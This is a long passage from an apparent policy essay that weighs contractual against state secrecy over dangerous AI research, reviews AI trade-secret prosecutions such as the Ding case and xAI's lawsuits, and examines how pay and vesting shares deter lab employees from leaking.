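The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority could be legitimate without consent. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he called the service conception, is that legitimate authority helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by relying on their own judgment. The matter must also be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself, such as the dose of a medicine but not the choice of a husband.

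A secrecy order could meet these conditions. A researcher already has good reason not to help people attack hospitals. She may not know whether a foreign intelligence service is looking for her method, or whether engineers could repair the vulnerable systems within a month. If an agency does know, it may judge better than she can when publication would be safe. On Raz's account, she should then follow the order, even if she has signed nothing.

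Raz also requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021) doubts that this condition is feasible even in general, and secrecy makes it harder to meet because the facts that would show the agency is right are often classified. The researcher has to rely on indirect signs, such as the agency's past record and whether anyone independent has seen the evidence.

A lab that calls a method too dangerous to publish is claiming, like a state that classifies research as dangerous, to judge the danger better than the researchers it restricts. The fact that its staff signed a contract is not evidence for that claim. The claim is plausible when it concerns the lab's own models, but much less plausible when it concerns foreign governments, on which a lab has few sources.

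Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected organizations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a lab that takes this step has "already conceded the central premise behind state control". That goes too far, since a lab can admit that some capabilities need controlling without admitting that the state should control them. But the lab can no longer justify its secrecy by its contracts alone, because it now claims to protect people who are not parties to them.

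### Cleared scientists also sign

A scientist who takes a job at a government weapons laboratory also signs a secrecy agreement, and she can resign. Her consent meets Simmons's standards. It may be better than the AI lab researcher's, since anyone who joins a weapons program knows that secrecy is a large part of the job. The argument from consent favors secrecy that people have agreed to over secrecy that they have not, but it gives companies no advantage over the state as such, because much state secrecy also rests on signed agreements.

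Defenders of the labs can partly justify contractual secrecy by pointing out that researchers have a choice of employer. A researcher who dislikes OpenAI's terms can apply to Anthropic, whereas a cleared scientist deals with a single government, whose secrecy obligations still bind the scientist in every later job. But the leading labs all demand confidentiality on broadly similar terms, so competition gives researchers more choice of employer than choice about secrecy. A researcher who wants to publish freely probably has to go somewhere with much less computing power.

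The comparison is closer when the government classifies a project already under way at a private lab and tells the staff to sign or leave. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, considers a similar proposal, in which a state would ask all citizens to consent or leave the country, and rejects it as coercive. The philosopher Joseph Tussman had defended such a choice, arguing that an unpleasant alternative does not make a decision involuntary and that to think otherwise is to "confuse convenience with necessity". Simmons answers that emigrants must leave behind their home, family and friends.

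A researcher who leaves a lab loses a project, some colleagues and perhaps a good deal of money, but she doesn't have to leave her country. Being told to sign or leave is therefore a much milder demand from an employer than from a state, and an agreement made under that pressure can still be valid. This changes if a state order covers a whole field of research, because leaving would then mean giving up her profession.

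Companies can also coerce people into secrecy. Departing OpenAI employees used to risk losing their vested shares if they refused to sign the company's exit agreement. Signing under that pressure is harder to defend as free consent than signing an ordinary clearance form.

### Agreeing to hide what nobody has found yet

Consent has to be informed, but a researcher signs the contract before the research exists. She cannot know whether it will require her to keep secret a faster way to clean data or evidence that the company's product helps people make weapons.

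People can authorize decisions they cannot foresee. Simmons mentions consenting to let a friend manage one's finances. Someone who does this accepts the risk of poor investments but hasn't agreed to let the friend bribe an official with the money. A confidentiality agreement has similar limits. It covers what a sensible person would expect a lab to hide, such as training methods, failed experiments and launch dates. It is doubtful at best that it also covers evidence of a serious danger to the public, and the lab should have to show that it does, since the lab wrote the terms.

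A separate worry is that many new employees sign without thinking about secrecy, and so may not have meant to take on a duty at all. The web page *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* describes Raz's example of a visitor who enters a park after seeing notice of its rules. She goes in to enjoy herself, not to take on obligations. Raz therefore requires less than Simmons does. It is enough that the person believes her act will change what others may or must do, and that observers will understand it that way. A researcher who signs because she wants to start work passes this test as long as she understands that signing will create a duty, even if she doesn't want one.

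State secrecy has the same problem as company secrecy, because cleared scientists also sign before they know what secrets they will have to keep. But the president's order on classification limits what officials may classify and why, whereas a typical company agreement covers everything nonpublic. The cleared scientist's consent is therefore arguably better informed, at least about the limits of what she has agreed to.

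### The public signed neither agreement

Simmons discusses the old legal maxim that no wrong is done to a willing person as one of the attractions of consent theory. Under this maxim, a researcher who freely accepted a lab's terms cannot complain that the lab wrongs her by holding her to them. But the maxim applies only to her. A family whose electricity depends on vulnerable software has not agreed to those terms. One person's consent can bind another only if the other has authorized her to give it, and the public has not authorized lab employees to consent on its behalf.

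Secrecy is legitimate toward the people who keep it if whoever imposes it has a right to their silence. It is legitimate toward everyone else if they have no justified complaint about being kept in ignorance. A contract that employees sign willingly can establish the first condition but not the second, because outsiders did not sign it.

Companies can fairly say that outsiders have no right to most of what they hide, such as a soft-drink recipe or Google's method of filtering training data. In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that people need some control over secrecy to protect what they are, what they intend, what they do and what they own. A company can defend its secrecy on versions of the last three grounds, to protect its plans, its unfinished work and its property.

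Bok was wary of extending such claims, and she discusses trade secrecy and state secrecy in separate chapters. "Secret practices protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others," she writes, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes. She offers no single rule for telling good secrets from bad, but her observation shows the limit of the company's reply. Owning a method gives a company a reason to keep it from competitors, but not a right to hide a danger from the people it might hurt.

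A defender of secrecy about dangerous information might appeal to what outsiders would agree to if asked, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hypothetical consent. Reasonable people would surely want researchers to keep quiet about an easy way to sabotage a power station, whoever employed the researchers and whether or not they had signed a contract. This argument may well justify the secrecy, but it doesn't depend on the contract.

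Another possibility is the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed. Under this principle, people who benefit from others' restraint in a shared scheme owe restraint in return. The public benefits when researchers keep a dangerous method quiet, so perhaps the public owes them some tolerance of secrecy. Rawls's version, however, requires that people accept the benefits. Simmons illustrates the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting it with a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. The man has benefited without accepting anything. People who do not know that a secret exists are in much the same position.

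### Voters, courts and shareholders

Perhaps elections can justify secrecy to the public even if employees' signatures cannot. The most important argument for preferring state secrecy is that a government answers to voters and courts, while a company answers to its owners, who may profit from hiding a danger. This argument depends on how well voters can supervise activities that are kept secret from them.

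*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) argues that the conflict over secrecy arises within democracy itself, because voters need information to hold officials to account, but some of the policies they want will work only in secret. Thompson and Amy Gutmann proposed that a government may hide the details of a policy only if it discloses the policy itself and the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens can then judge the policy in advance and review the details afterward.

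The test does not clearly separate companies from states. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was reasonably open about its secrecy, since it listed the kinds of detail it left out, although the public had no say in the decision. Google DeepMind was less open about its embargo on strategic papers, which outsiders learned of from scientists who spoke to a newspaper. The Trump administration was no more open about its framework for frontier models, which was still unpublished in mid-October 2026.

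The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that the test can restrain a government that wants to evade it. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), he writes that only the executive knows enough to estimate the harm from disclosure, and that relying on its estimate is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even explaining why something must be secret can reveal part of it. American officials used this reasoning for half a century to refuse requests for the most general facts about intelligence spending.

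Legislators and judges do not reliably check state secrecy. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the press, and judges usually defer to the agencies' estimates of harm. Later disclosure is no more reliable, since a new administration may have its own reasons to keep old files closed. Sagar concludes that democracies end up depending on leaks, and therefore on the judgment of unelected individuals.

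Mokrosinska is more hopeful, giving a "qualified 'yes'" in *State Secrecy and Democracy* to the question of whether secrecy can be a legitimate exercise of democratic authority. Sagar himself grants that the American investigation of the Iran-Contra affair and Britain's Scott Inquiry had some success. In both cases, public controversy forced officials to cooperate.

Sagar's criticism shows that public control of state secrecy is weak, but not that control of corporate secrecy is any stronger. People outside a company who suspect it of hiding something dangerous have no vote in its affairs. They can go to the press or stop buying its products, but only a court, a regulator or a legislature can compel an answer, and all of these are part of the state.

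The state loses much of this advantage when it acts informally, because voters and courts have little to review when nobody can say who made a decision or under which rule. The June order restricting access to Fable 5 is an example. The government believed that users could bypass the model's safeguards but, according to The Cairo Review, gave no evidence or specifics. Officials, intelligence agencies, labs and cloud companies seem to have improvised the decision together. The same problem arises with the cryptography findings that labs later withheld in consultation with the government.

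### One discovery, two orders to stay silent

Suppose a researcher at a private lab finds a cheap way to retrain any downloadable model to spot flaws in the software that runs power stations. She wants to warn people, but her manager tells her to say nothing.

The researcher signed a confidentiality agreement, so the lab has a claim to her silence. The lab can also release her from that promise whenever it likes, whether to warn power companies or to attract investors with an impressive paper. Either reason would end her contractual duty, which suggests that the duty has little to do with the danger. Even with the lab's permission, it would be wrong for her to publish the full method, because she had a duty not to help saboteurs before she signed anything, and no employer can waive it.

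Suppose she does the same work with a clearance under a Defense Department contract, and the department classifies the result. Neither her manager nor the official who briefed her can then release her from secrecy. Only someone with authority to declassify the method can, and under the rules, that person must consider the harm disclosure would cause. At least formally, her silence now depends on the public interest rather than on a company's convenience.

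If she had signed nothing and an agency relied on a statute alone, her consent would play no part. No such statute covers AI methods today. If one did, the agency's moral claim on her would depend on something like Raz's conditions. The agency could meet them if, for example, it knew that a hostile group was close to the same discovery and that repairs would take another month.

Neither order settles whether she ought to warn the power companies. Simmons describes a doctor who promised to speak at a dinner and then hears of an epidemic in a nearby town. He is still obliged to attend the dinner, but he ought to go to the town. A promise of secrecy can likewise be valid but outweighed. If the lab refuses to tell the power companies, and she can warn them without handing over the recipe, she probably ought to do so and accept that she has broken her word.

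The same reasoning holds under classification, but she has to allow for facts she cannot see. The agency may already have warned the companies in private. That possibility is a good reason to ask first and to take the question to more senior officials, but it doesn't justify staying silent indefinitely if nobody answers.

Suppose the silence hides wrongdoing: the recipe leaked months ago, but the lab is assuring customers and regulators that it is safe. Rawls held that consent to clearly unjust institutions creates no obligation. Simmons disagrees, arguing that a promise to a villain can still bind unless it is a promise to help with the villainy. Simmons's view fits this case better. The researcher no longer owes the lab any help in concealing the leak, but the lab's lie does not free her to publish the recipe or take the lab's other methods to a competitor. She may report the leak to a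 regulator or a lawyer, with legal protection if she suspects that the lab broke the law. If they do nothing, she may be morally justified in telling a journalist about the leak without revealing the method, though the lab could sue her.

In the government's version, officials caused the leak through carelessness and have misled Congress about it. Her promise does not cover this concealment either, and she can go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. If neither helps, telling the press may be a crime. According to *Live and Let Leak*, Shafer's (2014) review of Sagar's later book *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar would keep it a crime because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public.

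But Sagar also thinks an official can sometimes be justified in breaking the law to disclose a secret. The disclosure must reveal real wrongdoing, rest on sound evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and go no further than necessary, and the official should be willing to be identified. The researcher could meet these conditions by revealing the carelessness and the false testimony, but not by publishing the recipe.

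These conditions would apply equally well to a lab employee, because she too may be wrong about what the public needs to know and can do harm by revealing more than the wrongdoing.

### When each ground is the stronger

A contract is a stronger ground for secrecy than a state order when the information matters mainly to the company and its competitors. This assumes that the researcher knew the terms before she took the job, could have turned it down without great loss, and kept the right to report wrongdoing. Most algorithmic secrets probably matter mainly to companies in this way. A method for training a model at half the price is worth a great deal to a rival, but the public has no special claim to know about it. If a government classified such a method without evidence of wider danger, it would have a weaker claim to the researcher's silence than her employer.

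A state order justifies secrecy better than a contract does when disclosure could seriously hurt people outside the lab, when people who never signed a contract must also keep the secret, and when the government knows something relevant that the lab does not. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for classification in roughly these circumstances, although he has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and treat high-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. His main reason is Chinese espionage, which is a reason for better protection, but whether the state must provide that protection depends partly on whether the labs can.

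Even when information is dangerous, an agency has the right to keep it secret only if a published rule defines what it may classify, a reviewer can see the evidence and overrule it, and it must justify the secrecy again by a set date. Without these safeguards, the state's claim to speak for the public is not much better than the company's. When a lab decides on its own authority to keep a dangerous method secret, its contracts may oblige staff to stay quiet, but someone who answers to the public still has to decide whether the secrecy should continue.

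## What happened when AI secrecy cases reached court

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied files about Google's AI data centers while he was preparing to run a startup in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, and in September he sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison.

### What Ding took from Google

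Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI, run efficiently in its data centers. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he signed an employment agreement promising to hold Google's confidential information "in strict confidence" and to use it only for Google's benefit. He also promised not to take outside work that conflicted with Google's business.

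Ding took files about the hardware and software that train and run models, but not a model's weights or a training method. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for connecting GPUs, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google gave access to this material only to people whose jobs required it, including Ding.

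Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager told the jury that copying the text this way removed information identifying Google as the author, according to Law360's running case summary, *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, but based their case on 105 of them, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

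A few weeks after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023, Ding had also founded a company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software to manage large groups of AI chips. One Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said the company just had to "replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

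Google logged file transfers from its network but did not act on Ding's uploads for more than a year. In early December 2023 it noticed a new batch, which he had sent to a second personal account while in China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed an affidavit saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on December 26, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

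Three days later, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found a year of uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

### The charges and the trial

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, a new indictment divided the material into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. The espionage counts carried longer maximum sentences, but they also required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

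Most of their evidence on that point came from the last months of 2023. Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese state policies on AI. He applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. A Zhisuan memo from December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

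Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused. In an order quoted by Courthouse News, he wrote that the statute has no such requirement and that the word "espionage" in its title does not add one. But at a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported.

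The trial opened on January 12, 2026. Prosecutors argued Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail. Their experts testified that the files would let a competitor "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. An FBI agent said Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a reference.

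The defense called an expert who said that the documents were of little value to competitors and that nobody could reproduce Google's technology from them. Ding's lawyers described the copied text as personal notes and said that, like many people in Silicon Valley, he had planned a startup while still employed at a large company. The Wire China, a news magazine, reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody.

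On January 29, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The Washington think tank FDD (2026) thought the verdict might be a turning point, because prosecutors in such cases often struggle to prove that the defendant meant to benefit Beijing.

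### Why the espionage convictions failed

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Chhabria to overturn the whole verdict. In June 2026 he rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Later that month he refused an acquittal or a new trial, but put off deciding whether the government had proved an intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he decided that it had not and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, but left the seven theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

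A benefit to Ding's own startup was enough for the theft counts, but the espionage counts required that he intend or know that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the distinction between a private company in China and the Chinese government as central to the ruling.

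Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies began that autumn. At a hearing in June, Judge Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended during the uploads from his later conduct, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

Prosecutors first replied that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government, and that a reasonable jury could date the plan to May 2022. Chhabria had already called a similar inference "too great a leap" in May.

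Prosecutors then pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. By that time there was evidence that he was interested in state customers. But at the May hearing, Courthouse News reported, Chhabria said he could not see how moving the files to another device counted as a new theft, since Ding had completed the theft months earlier. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

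Part of the failure was particular to this trial, and prosecutors might do better if they charged and explained each act separately. The rest of the problem will probably recur. An engineer who takes files to found a company may not look for state customers until he needs revenue, after the theft is complete. A pitch that cites national policy is also weak evidence of loyalty to a government, because founders use such claims to convince investors that the market is large.

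Ding's lack of skill also helped him. The judge said the trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign state. A well-organized thief with a state customer lined up would be easier to convict of espionage.

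The ruling also bears on legitimacy. The government argued that a theft from a company was an offense against national security, and a judge examined the evidence and disagreed. Courts rarely examine the government's claims about classified information so closely.

### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

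The defense had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on how much the victim lost or how much the thief intended it to lose. According to MLex (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he intended financial harm. They cited the judge's own finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going.

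The owner of a copied secret still has it, and the damage comes when a competitor uses the copy. If the police catch the thief before then, the loss may be close to zero, however much the research cost. Measuring the loss this way is reasonable for punishing theft, but it is a poor measure of the danger that a foreign government might one day have obtained the files.

Ding is appealing his conviction. In October, two months after the government lost its argument about China in court, the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The order names five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The department did not have to convince a jury of what Ding intended in spring 2023 to impose the sanctions.

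### xAI's lawsuits against an engineer and a rival

Ding's employer went to the FBI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead sued an engineer and then the competitor that had recruited him.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had worked on its Grok models. In its complaint, xAI accuses Li of copying confidential files to a personal storage system and trying to conceal it, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. It also says he had just sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. In early September Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to preserve the situation while the case proceeded, and did not establish that Li had stolen anything.

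xAI's civil suit did produce a court order sooner than a criminal case could have. Lin restricted Li's work within about a week of xAI's complaint, whereas Chhabria sentenced Ding more than three years after the last of the charged uploads. For a company worried about a competitor's next model, a fast order is probably more useful than a prison sentence years later.

xAI's second suit, filed that September, accused OpenAI itself of hiring Li and other xAI staff in order to get at its secrets. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but let xAI try again with a revised complaint. She dismissed the case finally in June.

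The main weakness of xAI's complaint in February was that it described misconduct by xAI's former employees but hardly any by OpenAI. An employer is not liable just for hiring someone who has taken files. The complaint had to set out facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the theft, or that it acquired or used the secrets when it knew or should have known they were stolen, and it did not do so.

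Lin also reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. An interviewer who asks what an engineer built at xAI might be seeking secrets, but any employer would ask the same question to judge the engineer's ability. Because the question fits an innocent purpose at least as well as a guilty one, it does not by itself suggest that OpenAI was trying to steal anything. If it did, a company could sue over almost any interview a competitor held with one of its employees, and engineers would find it much harder to change jobs.

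The reasoning is sound, but it leaves labs exposed on methods short enough to pass on in conversation, which were already the hardest to protect. A job candidate describing a successful project may mention, without meaning to betray anyone, which approach worked and which ones the team gave up. Nobody needs to copy a file, and there may be no record of what was said. In its case against Li, xAI could at least point to particular files. A lab that suspects a competitor of learning a method in conversation will usually have much less to show a judge.

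### Other thefts of technology

Other defendants have received much longer sentences than Ding for trade-secret theft without being convicted of espionage. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, received a sentence almost four times as long as Ding's. He transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including technology that the US government uses to detect nuclear missile launches and to help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months and fined him $100,000, according to the Justice Department.

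Peter Williams, a former manager at the defense contractor L3Harris, stole software for breaking into computers and sold it to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2025 and received a sentence of a little over seven years. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner. This was the first use of a law against foreign beneficiaries of trade-secret theft, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

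In the best-known earlier case in the AI industry, Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car project before he joined Uber. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

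Prosecutors have won economic espionage cases when the foreign buyer was clearly state-controlled. Walter Liew sold DuPont's process for making a white pigment to companies controlled by the Chinese government. A jury convicted him in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $28 million in illegal profits, JD Supra reports. But the government never convicted the buyer, the state-owned Pangang Group. It dropped the charges in July 2026, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

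### How these sentences compare with those for leaking classified information

Harold Martin is the closest counterpart to Ding among people with clearances. As a contractor at the National Security Agency, he took home a huge quantity of classified files over about two decades. Prosecutors never showed that he had given any of them to anyone. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information without authorization, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

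Ding and Martin both took large numbers of files, and prosecutors did not prove in either case that anyone else had received them. This kept the estimated loss low in Ding's case and weakened the link to a foreign government. It mattered much less in Martin's case because keeping the documents was itself the crime, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he had a buyer, caused a financial loss or planned to help another country.

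The table compares the main cases. The sentences are those the court first imposed.

| Defendant | What the person did | Main conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Copied Google's AI data-center files while planning a startup | Trade-secret theft | 1 year less a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Took Google's self-driving car files before joining Uber | Trade-secret theft | 18 months; later pardoned |
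| Chenguang Gong | Took missile-detection technology from an employer | Trade-secret theft | 46 months |
| Peter Williams | Sold hacking tools to a Russian broker | Trade-secret theft | Just over 7 years |
| Walter Liew | Sold DuPont's process to Chinese state companies | Economic espionage | 15 years |
| David Petraeus | Gave notebooks of classified information to his biographer | Mishandling classified material (misdemeanor) | 2 years' probation |
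| Asif Rahman | Leaked documents on Israel's plans to strike Iran | Espionage Act | 37 months |
| Daniel Hale | Gave a reporter documents about drone strikes | Espionage Act | 45 months |
| Reality Winner | Sent one report on Russian election hacking to a news site | Espionage Act | 63 months |
| Harold Martin | Kept classified files at home | Espionage Act | 9 years |
| Jack Teixeira | Posted military documents in an online chat group | Espionage Act | 15 years |
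| Jinchao Wei | Sold Navy ship manuals to a Chinese intelligence officer | Espionage | Almost 17 years |

Sentences in the two groups overlap considerably. Williams received a longer sentence for stealing trade secrets than Winner, Hale or Rahman did for leaking classified documents, and Petraeus, a former CIA director, avoided prison. People who sold material to a foreign buyer generally received the harshest sentences, whichever law they had broken.

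Classification and trade-secret law differ most clearly in how they treat people who leak without making money. Winner gave away a single document, apparently out of conviction, and was sentenced to more than five years in prison. If the document had belonged to a lab, giving it away might not have been trade-secret theft. A researcher deciding whether to speak to the press therefore risks far more under classification than under a company contract. An engineer planning to sell files abroad faces a long sentence under either system.

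These are well-known cases, not a representative sample. Some defendants pleaded guilty in return for a lighter sentence, and others went to trial. Some of the material was also much more dangerous than the rest. The comparison is reasonable evidence of what prosecutors have to prove, but weaker evidence of how much harsher one system is than the other.

### What a handful of cases can show about deterrence

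At Levandowski's sentencing, the prosecutor argued that deterrence should weigh heavily in an industry "pervaded by hubris and greed", Courthouse News reported. Ding began uploading Google's files less than two years later. His case is weak evidence that deterrence failed, because nobody can count the engineers who considered copying files and decided against it.

Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Court records are a poor guide to that likelihood because they include only thefts that someone discovered. Google had guards, access controls and logs of file transfers, but still overlooked a year of uploads. It found them after Ding sent more files from China and presented his company at a public conference. An employee who took the same documents and quietly joined a competitor might never have appeared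 in court records.

Companies also have reasons not to report the thefts they do find. A trial can reveal more about the secret, and customers and investors learn that the company failed to protect it. A company can instead ask the former employee to return the files and sign a statement, or settle privately with the new employer. Google at first accepted Ding's signed statement that he had deleted everything. The matter might have ended there if he had not pitched his startup in public.

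Prosecutors then choose among the cases that reach them. Chhabria's remark about other countries suggests that a theft linked to China is more likely to become a criminal case than the same theft to benefit an American competitor. If so, an engineer moving between two labs in San Francisco has less reason to fear prison than the published cases imply. That engineer's greater risk is a civil suit like xAI's, which can disrupt a new job within days.

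All the trade-secret defendants in the table took or sold something that investigators could trace, such as documents or software. None went to prison for what they remembered about how a former employer trained its models. The threat of prosecution may well discourage people from copying files, especially at a company that logs every transfer, but these cases give no sign that it stops people from using what they know.

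## Pay, shares and mission as reasons to keep quiet

Most people who could pass on a lab's secrets will never be prosecuted or sued, so a frontier lab depends on them wanting to keep quiet. Labs pay well, grant shares that vest over several years, and recruit people who believe in the company's mission. A government that classified the same research could also appeal to a mission, but it could not easily match the pay and shares.

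### How shares tie an employee to a lab

A technology company usually grants a new employee shares that vest over about four years, meaning that the employee comes to own them in installments. If a lab grants an engineer shares worth $8 million on those terms, she owns $2 million of them after one year. If she then resigns or the lab dismisses her, she forfeits the other $6 million. Often nothing vests in the first months. Anthropic's initial wait is six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI dropped its own six-month wait for new hires in December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported.

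Unvested shares become a stronger reason to stay when the company's value rises. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its first employee share sale in May 2025 and at $900 billion about a year later. Each share gained less than those figures suggest, because the company issued new ones in that time. Even so, someone who joined in early 2025 would have held unvested shares worth many times what the employee or the company expected when they agreed on the grant. OpenAI's reported value was $1.25 trillion by November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

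Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them, and employees may owe tax on them before they can sell any. Labs therefore arrange occasional tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Wilson counts at least eight earlier sales at OpenAI in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion.

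Wilson, who writes for human resources managers, presents these sales as a way to keep staff, because people grow frustrated with wealth they cannot use. But a sale also weakens the company's hold on employees, who keep the cash whatever they do next. In Anthropic's sale in early 2026, investors wanted more shares than employees would sell, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). Employees may have expected a better price once the company listed on the stock market, which it filed to do in October. After a listing, employees can generally sell vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, so the lab no longer decides who can sell and when.

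### What labs and governments pay

Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff costs passed $100,000 per person per month in late 2026. That is more than $1.2 million a year, but as an average cost to the employer, it is a poor guide to what any particular researcher takes home. jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, guesses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

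Most American civil servants, including many scientists with clearances, work under a pay scale capped at just under $200,000 a year. The nuclear weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos, employ their scientists through contractors and can pay some of them more. Those scientists get secure jobs and good benefits, but generally no shares that might multiply in value. Anthropic's average cost per employee is about six times the civil-service maximum, although the comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is a total cost and the civil-service figure is a salary.

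Pay may therefore explain some of the difference in how researchers regard the two kinds of secrecy. A lab pays generously for silence, while a government expects it on an ordinary salary. If pay were the whole explanation, researchers would have little reason to object to an order that classified their work but left the lab to employ and pay them as before, and much more reason to object if the government moved the project to a federal laboratory.

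A milder order could still cost lab employees money. jhallard imagines the government forcing a lab to change its models. Investors get scared, employees' shares lose value, and the people who joined for the mission leave, followed by those who joined for the money. The scenario is an insider's guess, but it rests on the plausible assumption that lab employees hold much of their wealth in company shares, whose price would react to state control.

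### What a leak would cost

A simple calculation shows how much of a deterrent the shares provide. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real employee. The expected cost of leaking is the chance of detection multiplied by what the leaker would then lose:

expected cost = chance of detection × (unvested shares + career loss)

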